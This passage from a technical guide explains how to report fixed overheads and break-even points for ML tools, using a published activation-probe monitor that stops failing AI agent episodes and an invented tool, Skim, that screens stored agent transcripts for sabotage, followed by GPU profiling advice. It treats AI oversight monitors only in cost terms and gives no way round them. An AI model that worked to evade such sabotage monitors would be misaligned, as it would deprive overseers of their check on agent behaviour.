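Fixed overheads and the overtaking size are best reported together, because a method that needs a lot of preparation yields a net saving only after enough use. VNN-COMP measures one such overhead, each verifier's start-up time, but a tool's developer usually has several to add up.

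### The break-even formula

A formula published in July 2026 shows how to combine fixed costs with savings. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes to stop AI agents that are going to fail. An agent works through a task in rounds, and a full attempt is called an episode. After each of the first six rounds, a probe reads the agent's activations and ends the episode if failure looks likely. The developers need complete, labelled episodes to train the probes, so they spend computation before saving any. The number of later episodes needed to recover it is

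N = C_data / (s · C − C_mon)

C_data is the compute used once to collect the episodes, extract the activations and train the probes. C is the average compute per episode without the monitor, s is the fraction of C that the monitor saves, and C_mon is the compute used to run the monitor for one episode. C_data, C and C_mon must be in the same unit, such as generated tokens or GPU-seconds.

Suppose an average episode takes 5,000 tokens. Collecting 800 episodes then takes 4 million tokens, and extracting the activations and training the probes takes the equivalent of another million, so C_data is 5 million. If the monitor saves 30% of each episode and its own running cost is equivalent to 500 tokens, then

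N = 5,000,000 / (0.3 × 5,000 − 500) = 5,000 episodes

If the monitor used 1,400 tokens per episode, it would need 50,000 episodes to break even. At 1,500 or more, it would never break even, because monitoring each episode would use at least as many tokens as it saved.

In the tests, the monitor saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens when it aimed to let 90% of the successful episodes finish. But Ruan and colleagues counted only tokens and left the serving overhead unmeasured, so nobody knows C_mon for their monitor. It could be substantial. They mention that vLLM's built-in way of extracting activations writes them to shared storage and requires turning off chunked prefill. Anwar and Keshvadi's results imply that turning it on raised vLLM's throughput by about 17% at one load. Losing that much would more than cancel the 13.6% of tokens that the monitor saved in one of the weaker settings.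 (Their test used an older version of vLLM and long prompts, so the loss could be quite different for these agents.)

The formula also leaves out the episodes that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them. If the monitor saves a share s of the tokens and lets a share r of the successful episodes finish, the tokens per success change by a factor of (1 − s)/r. In the best setting this is 0.398/0.9, or 0.44, so the saving per success is 56%, slightly less than the headline figure. A monitor that saved 8% of tokens and lost 10% of successes would increase the tokens per success.

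Showing that the monitor rarely stops good episodes adds to C_data. To be 95% confident that it lets at least 99% of successful episodes finish, the developers need about 299 successful episodes that they haven't used for anything else, even if the monitor stops none of them. One of the agents succeeded in only 22% of its attempts on a harder set of tasks, so it would need roughly 1,350 attempts to produce that many.

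### A completed report for an invented tool

Suppose a team wants to check stored transcripts of AI agents for signs of sabotage. The baseline is a text monitor with 8 billion weights that reads all 4,000 tokens of each transcript. The team's new tool, Skim, uses a model with 100 million weights to select the 400 most suspicious tokens, and the text monitor reads only those. The numbers in this example are invented.

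| Item | Baseline | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, at 1% false alarms | Catches 90% | Catches 90% |
| Time per transcript, batch of 1 | 112 ms | 42 ms (2.7×) |
| Time per transcript, batch of 8 | 108 ms | 24 ms (4.5×) |
| Time per transcript, batch of 64 | 106 ms | 20 ms (5.3×) |
| Peak memory, batch of 64 | 52 GB | 22 GB |
| Largest batch | 110 | 800 |
| Counted FLOPs per transcript | 64 trillion | 7.2 trillion (8.9× fewer) |
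| Executed FLOPs per transcript | 64 trillion | 9.0 trillion (7.1× fewer) |
| Start-up time | 25 s | 40 s |
| One-time training | None | 6 GPU-hours |
| Transcript length at which Skim becomes faster | – | About 700 tokens |

Both tools ran on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. A full report would also give the versions of the driver, PyTorch and the serving engine, the settings from the engine's log, and how much the results varied across repeated runs.

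Skim executes more FLOPs than the team counted because it pads each selection to 512 tokens so that every transcript in a batch has the same shape. Its speedup is smaller than even the reduction in executed FLOPs, especially for single transcripts.

Skim's fixed start-up and training times determine who should use it. At a batch size of 64, Skim saves 86 milliseconds per transcript, so it makes up for its longer start-up after about 175 transcripts. It needs about 250,000 to make up for the 6 hours of training as well. A team with 10,000 transcripts would do better with the baseline unless someone else has already trained the selection model. At $3 per GPU-hour, checking a million transcripts would cost about $88 with the baseline and $17 with Skim, plus $18 for training.

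### Using a profile to find the cause

The team needs a profiler to find out whether Skim could be faster, because the measured speedup of 5.3 doesn't show this. Profilers record when each GPU kernel runs, and many also read the chip's counters, which show how many FLOPs a kernel executes and how many bytes it moves. The team can compare these figures with the chip's limits and with the least work the method requires.

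| What the profile shows | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Short kernels with gaps between them | The CPU can't start kernels fast enough | CUDA graphs, fusion, larger batches |
| Long gaps between groups of kernels | The GPU is waiting for a file, a copy or a decision | Doing other work during the wait |
| Full bandwidth, far more bytes than necessary | Separate kernels or a poor memory layout | Fusion, a better layout |
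| Full bandwidth, few unnecessary bytes | A hard memory limit | Smaller numbers, larger batches |
| Nearly full arithmetic speed | A hard arithmetic limit | Fewer executed FLOPs |
| Neither limit reached during a long kernel | An inefficient kernel or too little parallel work | A better kernel, larger batches |

A programmer can fix idle GPU time caused by waiting for a copy the program doesn't need yet. But if each step depends on the result of the last, as in an adaptive test, the GPU will sit idle between steps unless the method changes or other jobs fill the gaps. High memory bandwidth can also be misleading, because writing unnecessary intermediate results also raises it.

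Suppose the profile of Skim at a batch size of 64 divides the 20 milliseconds per transcript into 14 for the text monitor, 1.5 for the selection model and 4.5 in which the GPU waits for the CPU to cut out the selected passages. During its 14 milliseconds, the text monitor runs at 59% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, about the same as the baseline, so a better kernel would probably help both tools equally. But Skim could reduce the 4.5 milliseconds of waiting by having the CPU prepare one batch while the GPU processes another.

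To confirm this, the team should make the change and time the tool again without the profiler, which slows programs down. If the wait disappears completely, Skim will take 15.5 milliseconds per transcript and be 6.8 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the remaining gap between this speedup and the reduction in counted FLOPs comes from the padding. Packing the selections together without padding would cut the text monitor's time to about 11 milliseconds and raise the speedup to about 8.5 times.
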